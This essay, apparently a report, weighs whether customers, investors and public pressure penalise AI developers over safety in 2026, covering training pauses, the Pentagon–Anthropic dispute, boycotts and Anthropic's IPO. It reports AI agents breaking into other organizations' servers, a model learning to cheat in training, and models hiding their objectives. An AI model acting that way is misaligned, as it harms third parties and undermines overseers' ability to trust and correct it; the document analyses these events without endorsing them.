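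The effect of the incident is harder to separate from the effect of its becoming public. After OpenAI's agents caused an outage on July 4, the company fixed the faults it had found and restarted its hacking tests within days. It paused training for two weeks only after the break-in at another company became public. Publicity may have led to the pause, but so may a better understanding of what had happened. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not yet realize what the agents had been doing.

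Anthropic's actions before the summer show that a developer can slow down without a public scandal. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model was learning to cheat. In April it stopped changing its reinforcement learning environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the underlying system, and it found problems in more than 10% of the environments. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, although some news reports listed this as part of its response to the July incidents. These are Anthropic's own accounts, and the company had commercial reasons to act, because a model that cheats is a worse product. Even so, these actions make it more likely that Anthropic would have paused in August without outside pressure.

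The secrecy of the summer pauses also counts against public pressure as the main cause. A company that stops training to satisfy its critics would normally tell them at once. Anthropic disclosed its pause only after most of the work had resumed, and OpenAI disclosed only part of its slowdown while it was happening. They may have wanted to finish the repairs before describing them, and may also have feared how other audiences would react. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lose customers to a more capable rival.

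Legal risk may have added to the case for stopping. By August 19 lawmakers and state attorneys general wanted explanations from OpenAI, and the company's lawyers could have expected this when its models broke into someone else's servers. Astra also put OpenAI at risk of fines under SB 53 if the company violated its own safety framework, but this was a minor worry because the law capped fines at $1 million. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power just to investigate the break-in. Lawsuits from victims could have cost much more than the fines or the investigation, so they are the more plausible legal motive.

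The companies' plans to sell shares to the public could have pushed them toward or away from a pause, because either another break-in or a long delay to the next model might have frightened investors. Some people also suspected that OpenAI was advertising. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that investors read its stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones. This might explain why OpenAI was willing to publish so much about the break-in, but not why it would hold back its largest training run. In an interview released on September 12, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

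Fear of regulation explains the September statements better than the summer pauses. President Trump had signed an order in June setting up federal vetting of the most advanced models before release, so the companies already had reason to look responsible. But much of the later pressure came too late to start the pauses. Senator Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on August 10, after OpenAI's pause had begun. The sponsors of several state AI laws issued their warning on September 3, when most of the paused training had resumed (New York State Assembly, 2026).

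By the time Amodei published his essay, the threat was much closer. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. The leaders may still have been sincere. They had been lobbying for regulation even before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in mid-July, though critics already worried that the resulting rules would entrench the biggest companies.

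### Could anyone outside check?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the changes of pace "a good first step". But he told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not ad hoc decisions to slow down. Under such a system, companies would know in advance what would oblige them to stop and that their rivals faced the same limit, and outsiders could confirm that they had stopped.

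Toner, the former OpenAI director, was more encouraged. She thought the company's August pause could guide how developers handle safety concerns in future, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). To her, pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether developers choose to or have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period.

Her approach requires someone to decide when the standard has been met, and in all three pauses the company decided for itself. In September OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It later resumed, and outsiders found out three weeks afterwards. Meanwhile, METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched every one that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified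 the fixes.

Anthropic had already misjudged its own safeguards. Mills and Sabin note that the company had previously argued it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails. After the July incidents, it admitted that its hacking tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence. In its August post, it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry, in addition to each company's own decisions.

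The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had said that competition discouraged companies from slowing down alone, and the pauses only partly contradict them. Both companies slowed down without waiting for the government or each other, but only for days or weeks, on part of their work, and to fix faults that also threatened their business. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, argues that slowing down alone is hard even when it serves a company's commercial interests, and harder when it is a sacrifice. A company that stopped for months before anything had gone wrong would be making that sacrifice, and its rivals could use the time to overtake it. The signatories wanted government tools for this situation, though Schulman also hoped developers would voluntarily start designing them before the government got involved.

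## Do customers leave developers over safety?

When OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their training in 2026, they had to worry about losing customers to a more capable rival. Customers could also punish a reckless developer by leaving, but only if they heard about the recklessness, had an alternative and cared about the people at risk. Individuals, businesses and governments differ on all three conditions.

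| Customer | What it can observe | Cost of switching | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | News stories, and how the chatbot treats them | Low, apart from habits and saved history | Users suffer from bad advice and leaked data, outsiders from cyberattacks or weapons |
| Businesses | Their own tests, contract terms, developers' reports | Higher, because engineers have to rebuild and retest software | The business suffers from errors and leaks, outsiders from most misuse |
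| Governments | All of this, plus classified briefings and official evaluations | Highest where agencies have built a model into sensitive systems | Both the agency and the citizens it answers to |

In the largest dispute of 2026 between a developer and a customer, the US government punished the developer for setting limits. It did so even though governments seem to be the customers best placed to demand safety, since they know the most and answer to the people a catastrophe would hurt.

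### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two could not agree on how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that its models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes, and in February 2026 it threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products endanger national security. After Anthropic still refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon applied the label.

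Any customer may stop buying, and that alone would be an informal sanction. The label goes further because it legally bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the original threat as broader, banning any company that worked with the government from working with Anthropic.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in California called one of them "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon's position on AI (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block military tasks that the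 Pentagon thought the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws. The second is more worrying for safety. Developers limit misuse partly by training their models to refuse certain tasks, and the majority accepted a developer's power over its model's behaviour as grounds for excluding the developer. Other developers can now expect that they may lose more than the contract itself if they disagree over limits.

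The pressure did not make Anthropic give up its limits. It may have more influence on developers that want to avoid the same treatment, much as OSHA's press releases mainly affected workplaces near the one OSHA had fined. That influence would be hard to detect, because a developer that decides not to ask for a limit has no reason to say so.

Anthropic could also lose private-sector business over the dispute. Its prospectus warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A company that depends on Pentagon contracts has good reason to hesitate before building its software around Claude, whatever its view of autonomous weapons.

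Leaving was slow even for a customer this determined. Seven months after the order, the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its systems.

### QuitGPT

On Saturday, February 28, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Many users were furious, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to boycott ChatGPT. Some also objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The objections were mainly to military use and politics. Surveillance and autonomous weapons are dangers of AI, but the boycotters had learned nothing new that weekend about OpenAI's tests for biological weapons or its ability to control more advanced models.

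*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates by the analytics company Sensor Tower that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app 295% more often on Saturday than on Friday, and that one-star reviews rose by 775%. But few people delete an app on an ordinary day. If 0.1% of users normally do so, a 295% rise brings the figure to about 0.4%. The number of Americans using the app each day was only 2% lower than the week before.

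Visits to ChatGPT's website fell more, by 17% on Sunday compared with the week before. Lee gives the comparison date as February 23, a Monday, so part of the drop may just reflect the difference between a weekday and a weekend. Visits to Claude's website rose by 6% in the same comparison, too little to account for the visits ChatGPT lost.

The QuitGPT campaign said more than 1.5 million people had taken action. According to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, this included people who had only shared a message or registered on the campaign's website. Even if all of them had cancelled, they would have been about one in 600 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

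The campaign's effect on ChatGPT is hard to find by May. Edison Research asked about 1,000 American adults in early February, before the boycott, and another 1,000 in mid-May which chatbots they had used in the past week. PPC Land (2026) reported the results:

| Used in the past week | February 5–9 | May 14–18 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 43% |
| Google Gemini | 25% | 38% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 14% | 17% |
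| Claude | 4% | 9% |
| Grok | 7% | 6% |

Sampling error would not readily explain a gain as large as ChatGPT's. Gemini grew faster, so ChatGPT might have gained more without the boycott, but ChatGPT had been losing share to Gemini for months. Between August 2025 and February 2026, ChatGPT's share of daily US users of the seven leading chatbot apps fell from 57% to 42%, while Gemini's rose from about 13% to 25%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Google puts Gemini into Android phones and its search engine, so many people could start using it without any complaint about OpenAI.

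Falling market share can be mistaken for a boycott. Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT had less than half the market by the end of May, but also had more than a billion monthly users. Its share fell as the overall market grew.

Claude fared better after the dispute, and its gains outlasted the news coverage. In surveys of Americans by the research group Epoch AI, the share who had used Claude in the past week rose from 3.0% in early March to 4.4% in mid-March and was 4.3% in early April. Each survey included only 50 to 90 Claude users, and the upward trend is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing ten services at once. Epoch AI also warns that it cannot link the rise to any particular event using this survey.

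Claude's rise may have had several other causes. Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl in February. Claude had also been climbing Apple's US download rankings for a month, from 124th place on January 28 to first on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Apptopia attributed Claude's success largely to a better product and advertising, and noted that the share of users abandoning the app had fallen from 55% in August to 36% in February. But Lee found that Claude's subscription revenue from the app rose 28% on February 27 and another 25% the next day, while Anthropic's refusal was in the news. The dispute probably sped up a rise that was already under way.

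Similarweb, which measures web traffic, also found that 45% of new Claude users were still using it six months later, up from 25% (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). Boycotters who stayed that long may have done so because they liked the product.

*Pathways to AGI* takes the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its commercial interests may fit together better than critics had assumed. The episode supports a narrower conclusion, because this refusal attracted unusually good publicity. Anthropic had refused a demand that anyone could understand, from an administration that many of its potential customers disliked, and a large rival agreed to a deal the next day. A company that delayed a model to finish a biological-weapons test would probably gain far fewer subscribers, and the delay would annoy some of its existing ones.

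### After the July break-in

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an incident that made headlines and was much closer to what safety researchers fear than a military contract is. It was also a second test of whether OpenAI's customers would leave over safety, less than five months after the first.

Customers do not appear to have left. The number of ChatGPT sessions on the web and in the app was roughly flat from July 2025 to June 2026. It began to rise in July, the month of the break-in, and reached a record 61 billion in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Students returning to their studies could explain part of the increase from summer to September, but not why the figure was higher than in the previous September.

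These figures count sessions rather than people, so heavier use by some could hide the departure of others. They also don't show how fast ChatGPT would have grown without the break-in. In *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*, Guaglione (2026) described ChatGPT in September as still losing ground to Gemini and Claude, although that trend had begun long before July. Record use makes a large loss of customers unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

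People were not turning away from AI in general either. The share of American adults using it at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

Customers had little personal reason to leave, because the break-in harmed other organizations and did not make ChatGPT work any worse. When OpenAI disclosed more incidents in September, it said that some of the websites involved belonged to governments, universities and public agencies (Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes*). A university whose website went down could complain or sue, but cancelling a few subscriptions would have cost OpenAI little.

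### Businesses and cheap Chinese models

OpenAI suggested in 2024 that its business customers were evidence of its safety, because most of the largest American companies would not use unsafe models. If businesses do choose models based on safety, they would probably avoid developers with poor safety records, or at least need a good reason to use them.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The report found that companies were choosing these models because they were cheap, performed nearly as well as frontier models and were easy to customize. Its main examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

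Airbnb uses versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, for customer support. One assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Alibaba received a D- in July's AI Safety Index. Many programmers were also using Chinese models before the investigation began. In February, while people were deleting ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax was the most used on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers.

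Airbnb did pay some attention to safety. It ran its customized models with US-based service providers, which should make it harder for a Chinese developer to see its customers' data. This addresses a risk to Airbnb and its users, but not the risk that somebody else will download the same model, remove its safeguards and use it for an attack.

The committees think this second risk is growing. They cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as a model that an American company had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the safeguards from Z.ai's model would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The American developer has a commercial interest in warning about a cheap competitor, but the government's standards institute also judged Z.ai's model the most capable open-weight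 model at hacking so far. The report says that an attacker used a tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean banks that autumn, a kind of attack that a bank can suffer even if it never chose to use the model.

A sensible business might still choose a risky model because much of the potential harm falls on others. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model saves the business $3 million a year but adds a 1% chance of an error that would cost it $50 million and a 0.1% chance of an incident that would cost outsiders $5 billion. The expected losses are $0.5 million for the business and $5 million for everyone else. The choice is bad for society, but the business comes out $2.5 million ahead unless somebody makes it pay for the harm to others.

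Leaving would not put much pressure on these developers anyway. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid them, so there was no revenue to withdraw. A business that stopped using a free model would mostly deprive its developer of less immediate benefits, such as influence, future business and the separate agreements that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate.

People who use products built on a developer's model know even less than the companies that build them. A company can download a model, adapt it and sell it under another name in its own product. Someone who asks an app for help with a booking cannot easily find out which developer trained the model that answers, let alone how that developer tests for dangerous capabilities.

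Safety could still be a selling point. The committees chose their three companies to illustrate the problem, so the examples cannot show what share of businesses would accept a low-graded developer. A business might use a cheap model to summarize complaints and pay more for a trusted one to handle medical records. Anthropic sells heavily to businesses, and about 45% of its revenue comes from the service through which other companies build on its models, according to Rijo. But Claude is also good at programming and other technical work, so those sales do not show how much customers would pay for caution alone. Measuring that would require comparing models with similar abilities and prices but different safety records.

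The July break-in started an argument among large technology companies, but that argument did little to penalize weak safeguards. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that within days Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. Their case was reasonable, because defenders can use such models too. Dozens of companies also formed an alliance to develop open cybersecurity tools. Many signatories make or sell AI themselves, so they were protecting their own business as well as their choice of supplier.

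The government could change what businesses buy by changing what it buys. The House chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Companies that wanted federal contracts would then have to find out which models their software contained. In September Congress was also advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). Both measures select models mainly by country, so an American developer that skipped a safety test would lose nothing under them and might gain customers from its Chinese competitors.

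### Which failures do customers notice?

OpenAI's customers reacted more visibly to a contract in February than to a break-in by its models in July. The contract was easy to understand and involved a political question people already felt strongly about, and switching to Claude was an obvious way to object. The break-in was a technical failure that harmed a third party. Anthropic had also just reported unauthorized intrusions by its own models, so users who wanted to leave OpenAI over the break-in had no clearly better alternative.

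Customers are more likely to act when a failure harms them directly, such as a leak of private chats or a model that deletes company files. Share prices followed the same pattern in the British financial cases. The Pentagon also acted in its own interest. It feared that a supplier might stop a model from doing what the Pentagon wanted, and treated that as a security failure.

If a developer shortens its tests for biological weapons, its customers will probably notice only that the next model arrives sooner.

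## Do investors punish danger or caution?

Unlike most customers, investors have a financial reason to care when a developer skips a safety test. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so anything that might lead to lawsuits, stricter laws or a ban on its models should lower today's share price. A delayed product also lowers the price, and investors can see a delay far more easily than a skipped test.

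### What investors can do

An investor who dislikes a company's conduct can sell its shares. The buyer pays for them, so the company loses no money and suffers only if enough investors sell to push the price down. It then raises less money from any new shares, and the shares it gives its staff are worth less. Buyers who don't mind the conduct weaken this effect, because they can buy the shares at the lower price.

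Refusing to provide new money is more direct, and it works best on a private company that spends more than it earns. The Japanese investment group SoftBank used this power on OpenAI in 2025, though not for safety reasons. SoftBank could cut its planned investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year to give investors ordinary shares instead of capped returns. OpenAI restructured that October, but it also had other reasons to. No investor is known to have made a comparable sum depend on a safety test.

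Large investors can also negotiate seats on the board, and holders of voting shares can elect directors and propose resolutions. Finally, investors can sue. The penalty is then a legal one, but investors decide whether to bring the case. Alphabet, Google's parent company, agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to shareholders who said it had concealed a flaw that exposed users' data. But shareholders sue over being misled, so a company that fully describes a danger in advance has less to fear from them if the harm occurs.

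### How to measure a reaction

The event studies of pollution and fraud measured how far a share moved beyond what the market's own movement would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here β is the percentage the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is the share's average return on days when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from past returns, usually over several months before the news.

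Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 3.3% on September 14, 2026. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 0.48% that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). If α is zero and β is 1.8, the expected return is 1.8 × −0.48%, or about −0.9%, and the abnormal return is −3.3% − (−0.9%), or −2.4%.

Such a fall may still be due to chance. If Nvidia's abnormal returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a move at least this large in either direction happens on about one trading day in five. Researchers therefore prefer to average across many companies or events.

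The method needs a listed company, a clear date and no other important news that day. Alphabet came close to meeting these conditions in February 2023, when an advertisement for its chatbot Bard included a wrong answer about a space telescope. Its shares fell by 7.7%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion, on a day when the S&P 500 fell by 1.1%. The mistake endangered nobody, but it suggested that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had announced its own AI search engine the day before. Google also held a presentation that day that disappointed many viewers, so the error may not explain the whole fall. Investors can evidently react strongly to an AI failure when they think it threatens sales.

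### A break-in without a share price

Nobody can run the same calculation for the Hugging Face break-in, the most serious safety failure of July 2026, because OpenAI was a private company. Anthropic, which disclosed its own models' intrusions nine days later, was also private. A private company's valuation changes only when it sells shares or someone arranges a deal, and these events are often months apart.

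The shares of OpenAI's listed backers are a poor substitute. If the break-in reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, from $1 trillion to $900 billion, a backer worth $3.8 trillion that owned a quarter of OpenAI would lose $25 billion. That is less than 0.7% of the backer's own value and would be indistinguishable from ordinary daily movements in its share price.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, offer another rough measure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses them to estimate that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4% when the public learned its third-quarter revenue. Revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, which was a slowdown for the company. The estimated fall after this somewhat disappointing growth is larger than most share-price falls after environmental violations, but these markets are small and the estimate is informal.

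### The September slowdown

The chief executives' September 12 calls for a slowdown affected the stock market. The following Monday, shares in many companies that supply or finance AI developers fell sharply. The figures below come from The News International and Xinhua.

| Company or group | Connection to AI development | Change on September 14 |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Major investor in OpenAI | −13% |
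| ASML | Machines for making chips | −6% |
| Micron and Sandisk | Memory and storage | about −5% |
| AMD | AI chips | −4% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.3% |
| TSMC | Manufactures chips for others | −1.2% |
| S&P 500 technology companies | Mixed | −1.67% |
| S&P 500 communication companies | Include Alphabet and Meta | +2.79% |

The fall in chip shares is better read as an estimate of what caution would cost chip suppliers than as a penalty for unsafe conduct, because Nvidia had not skipped a test or lost control of a model. Developers that train fewer large models buy fewer chips, whether they slow down out of prudence or because they have run out of money.

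The developers' own shares moved the other way. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, and explained that investors had begun separating companies that depend on endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis Hassabis had just endorsed the slowdown, and Alphabet's shareholders did not punish the company. They may have liked the idea only because every company would slow down together. Either an agreed slowdown or a pause by Google alone would save Alphabet money, but pausing alone would also hand customers to a rival.

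Other news also affected prices that day. Oil rose after Saudi Arabia closed a pipeline, the interest rate on 30-year US government debt reached 5.38%, and traders put the chance of a rate rise that week at 88%. Higher rates tend to hurt companies whose profits are expected far in the future. But they don't easily explain why chipmakers fell while Alphabet and Meta rose, so the talk of a slowdown probably mattered too.

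The fall in SoftBank's share price is harder to interpret. Altman had just delayed OpenAI's share offering until 2027, citing safety work, so SoftBank would have to wait longer for a market price on its investment and a chance to sell. Investors may well have been punishing SoftBank for OpenAI's caution. They may also have suspected that OpenAI's business was weaker than they had thought.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, Hornstein reported that the pledges had unsettled some of the start-ups that bought the two companies' models, but could not yet tell how the pledges would affect the companies' planned share offerings. Two months later, investors had the chance to value one of the developers directly.

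### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the US public must publish a prospectus describing its business and its risks. Anthropic filed the first version of its prospectus on October 26, and warnings fill about 90 of the roughly 300 pages. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a statement that advanced AI could, without proper safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic added that its best models could already meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and that people had already got around its incomplete safeguards.

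Some of the warnings concern Anthropic's ability to detect problems in its models. Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models. It also said that its models were getting better at hiding their objectives, so its alignment measurements might become less reliable.

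Anthropic treated reputation as a financial risk in its IPO filing. It listed Amodei's personal standing among the things that could hurt the business, and said the dispute with the Pentagon could do significant damage whichever side won in court. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". That gives a company a reason to speak less openly about danger, since its candour might cost shareholders money.

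Readers disagreed about how frank the risk disclosures were. Nolan called them perhaps the wildest from any company trying to go public. Mowshowitz, who has followed AI safety closely for years, thought Anthropic was playing down the danger. He noted that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, mostly as a concern others had raised, and otherwise treated alignment as an ordinary technical problem. Both descriptions are fair. Few companies have told prospective shareholders that their product might contribute to human extinction, but Anthropic's leaders have said much more alarming things elsewhere.

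The warnings are also weaker evidence of honesty than they would be in a speech. US law punishes companies for leaving out important risks but seldom for including too many, so lawyers advise listing everything. The more specific admissions are more informative, because Anthropic could have described its safeguards as imperfect without saying that people had already defeated them.

Anthropic presented caution as a risk as well. It told investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). As an example, it disclosed that it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of model weights. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI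 training* (2026) also put the delay in its headline. Companies had neglected this problem, doing worse on the security of model weights than on any of their other White House commitments. Anthropic still listed its work on the problem among the things that might reduce investors' returns.

Anthropic offered only limited caution. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the company would give independent evaluators access to its systems even if no other developer did, but would slow its research only if the whole industry did. He also found that its business plan depended on using AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. A shareholder could not reasonably have bought the shares expecting Anthropic to pause for long on its own.

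### Who can stop a release?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must therefore balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty makes it harder for a shareholder to win a lawsuit over an expensive delay, but it does less to compel a delay, because Delaware courts generally accept any balance that informed directors without a conflict of interest could reasonably have struck. People who would be hurt by a catastrophe cannot sue over the balance unless they also own shares.

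Anthropic's votes are divided among several groups:

| Group | What it controls | Financial stake in these rights |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees | Generally elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| The seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | None, though the founders also own ordinary shares |
| Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters | None |
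| Ordinary public shareholders | One vote per share, within the remaining 49.9% | Full |

The founders hold their 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. They could defeat a resolution to publish more safety tests, or one to drop safety tests and ship faster, even if every other voter supported it. Public shareholders therefore have little power to punish either danger or caution by voting.

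The Trust was meant to protect the company's mission from commercial pressure, and its trustees have no money at stake. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He also thinks it looks more like a good general governance body than one focused on AI safety. Employees with valuable shares do not always side with the people appointed to guard a mission, as the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI showed.

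Outside shareholders would find it very hard to enforce the Trust's terms against Anthropic. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that to sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep them throughout the case. A tenth of all Anthropic's shares was worth about $175 billion at the close of the first day's trading. The qualifying stake would cost somewhat less, because some shares carry no votes, but only a handful of institutions could assemble one.

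Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first judge whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough and whether its plans are adequate. The board and the Trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals already pose similar risks, which is a tempting excuse for weak precautions. Sharma asks what would happen if the two bodies disagreed with management while customers waited for a promised model. Nobody outside the company can answer that yet.

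### The offering in November

Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, including about 24 million sold by existing holders (Anthropic, 2026). When the sale closed two days later, the banks running it had bought another 147 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). That brought the total from $81 billion, already a record, to about $93.5 billion.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The same day, major American indexes fell to seven-month lows and protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

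Investors read a warning about human extinction and bought Anthropic's shares anyway, but the first-day rise is little evidence of how they weighed the warning. New American shares have risen by nearly a fifth on average on their first day since 1980, because banks usually set the price low enough to be sure of selling them all. Anthropic's rise was ordinary by that standard. An event study cannot measure investors' reaction to the warning either, because a share that has never traded has no past returns from which to estimate α and β. The price also fell by about 13% between the opening and the close that day, a swing much too large to reflect changing opinions of Anthropic's safety work.

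A longer comparison is a little more useful. In May, private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. At the November offer price, it was worth about $1.5 trillion. In between, the company admitted that its models had broken into other organizations' systems, paused some of its training, lost a court case against the Pentagon and called for an industry-wide slowdown. Its value still rose by about half, despite both the danger and the caution.

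Revenue growth explains much of the increase in Anthropic's value. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its revenue for all of 2025, which was $4.6 billion. Growth that fast could easily hide a penalty. If worries about safety had reduced the company's value by 3%, the loss would have been about $45 billion, far more than any fine under SB 53, but nobody could have detected it in the price. Anthropic's managers couldn't have detected it either, so they couldn't have learned anything from the sanction.

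There are hints of investor resistance to Anthropic's IPO. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* cited reports that the company would seek a $2 trillion valuation, and the offering valued it at about a quarter less. But investors were already nervous about AI companies in general, and no evidence links the lower valuation to safety.

The sale also made it harder for investors to pressure Anthropic by withholding money. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the sale, and it then added most of the proceeds. Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, so a fund that declined to buy on principle would have left more for others. But Anthropic will probably need investors again if its revenue growth slows, because it has committed to so much spending. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800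 billion, and EconoTimes later put its infrastructure commitments at $900.9 billion.

### Shareholder votes at the technology giants

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been public companies for much longer, and small shareholders have repeatedly asked them to disclose more about AI. At the time of the votes below, anyone who had held $2,000 of shares for three years could generally put a proposal to the annual meeting. The board usually doesn't have to follow a proposal, even if it passes.

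| Company and meeting | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on misinformation created with AI | about 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Create a board committee on AI | about 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on misinformation created with AI | about 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on misinformation created with AI | about 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the sources of AI training data | about 36% |

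All five proposals failed, but the percentages for Meta and Alphabet understate support among shareholders other than the founders. Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes at Meta through shares with ten votes each. If he opposed the proposal, as the board recommended, the 17% in favour came from the other 39%, so more than 40% of the votes outside his control supported it. At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin had about 51% of the votes, so by the same reasoning support among everyone else was about 36%. Both estimates assume that everybody voted, but many small investors don't, so support among the other shareholders who did vote was probably higher.

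Each share has one vote at Microsoft and Amazon, so founder control does not explain the results there. Most investors either agreed with management that the companies were already doing enough or didn't think the reports were worth the effort. The higher vote in December 2024 went to a proposal from a conservative group about whether Microsoft obtained its training data lawfully and ethically. Copyright suits over training data were already costing AI companies money, so shareholders had a direct financial reason to ask.

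A defeated proposal can still influence managers who want to avoid a larger vote against them the following year. Microsoft published its first report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after the misinformation proposal received 21% of votes. The vote explains little of that decision, because Microsoft had already promised in July 2023 to publish such a report.

None of the five proposals covered biological weapons, escaping models or loss of control. Misinformation and training data are easier to explain to a fund manager than these risks, and more likely to cause trouble within a few years. Investors also could not file such proposals at OpenAI, because it had no public shareholders, and Anthropic's founders can now outvote everyone who bought its shares.

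### Investors who own a bit of everything

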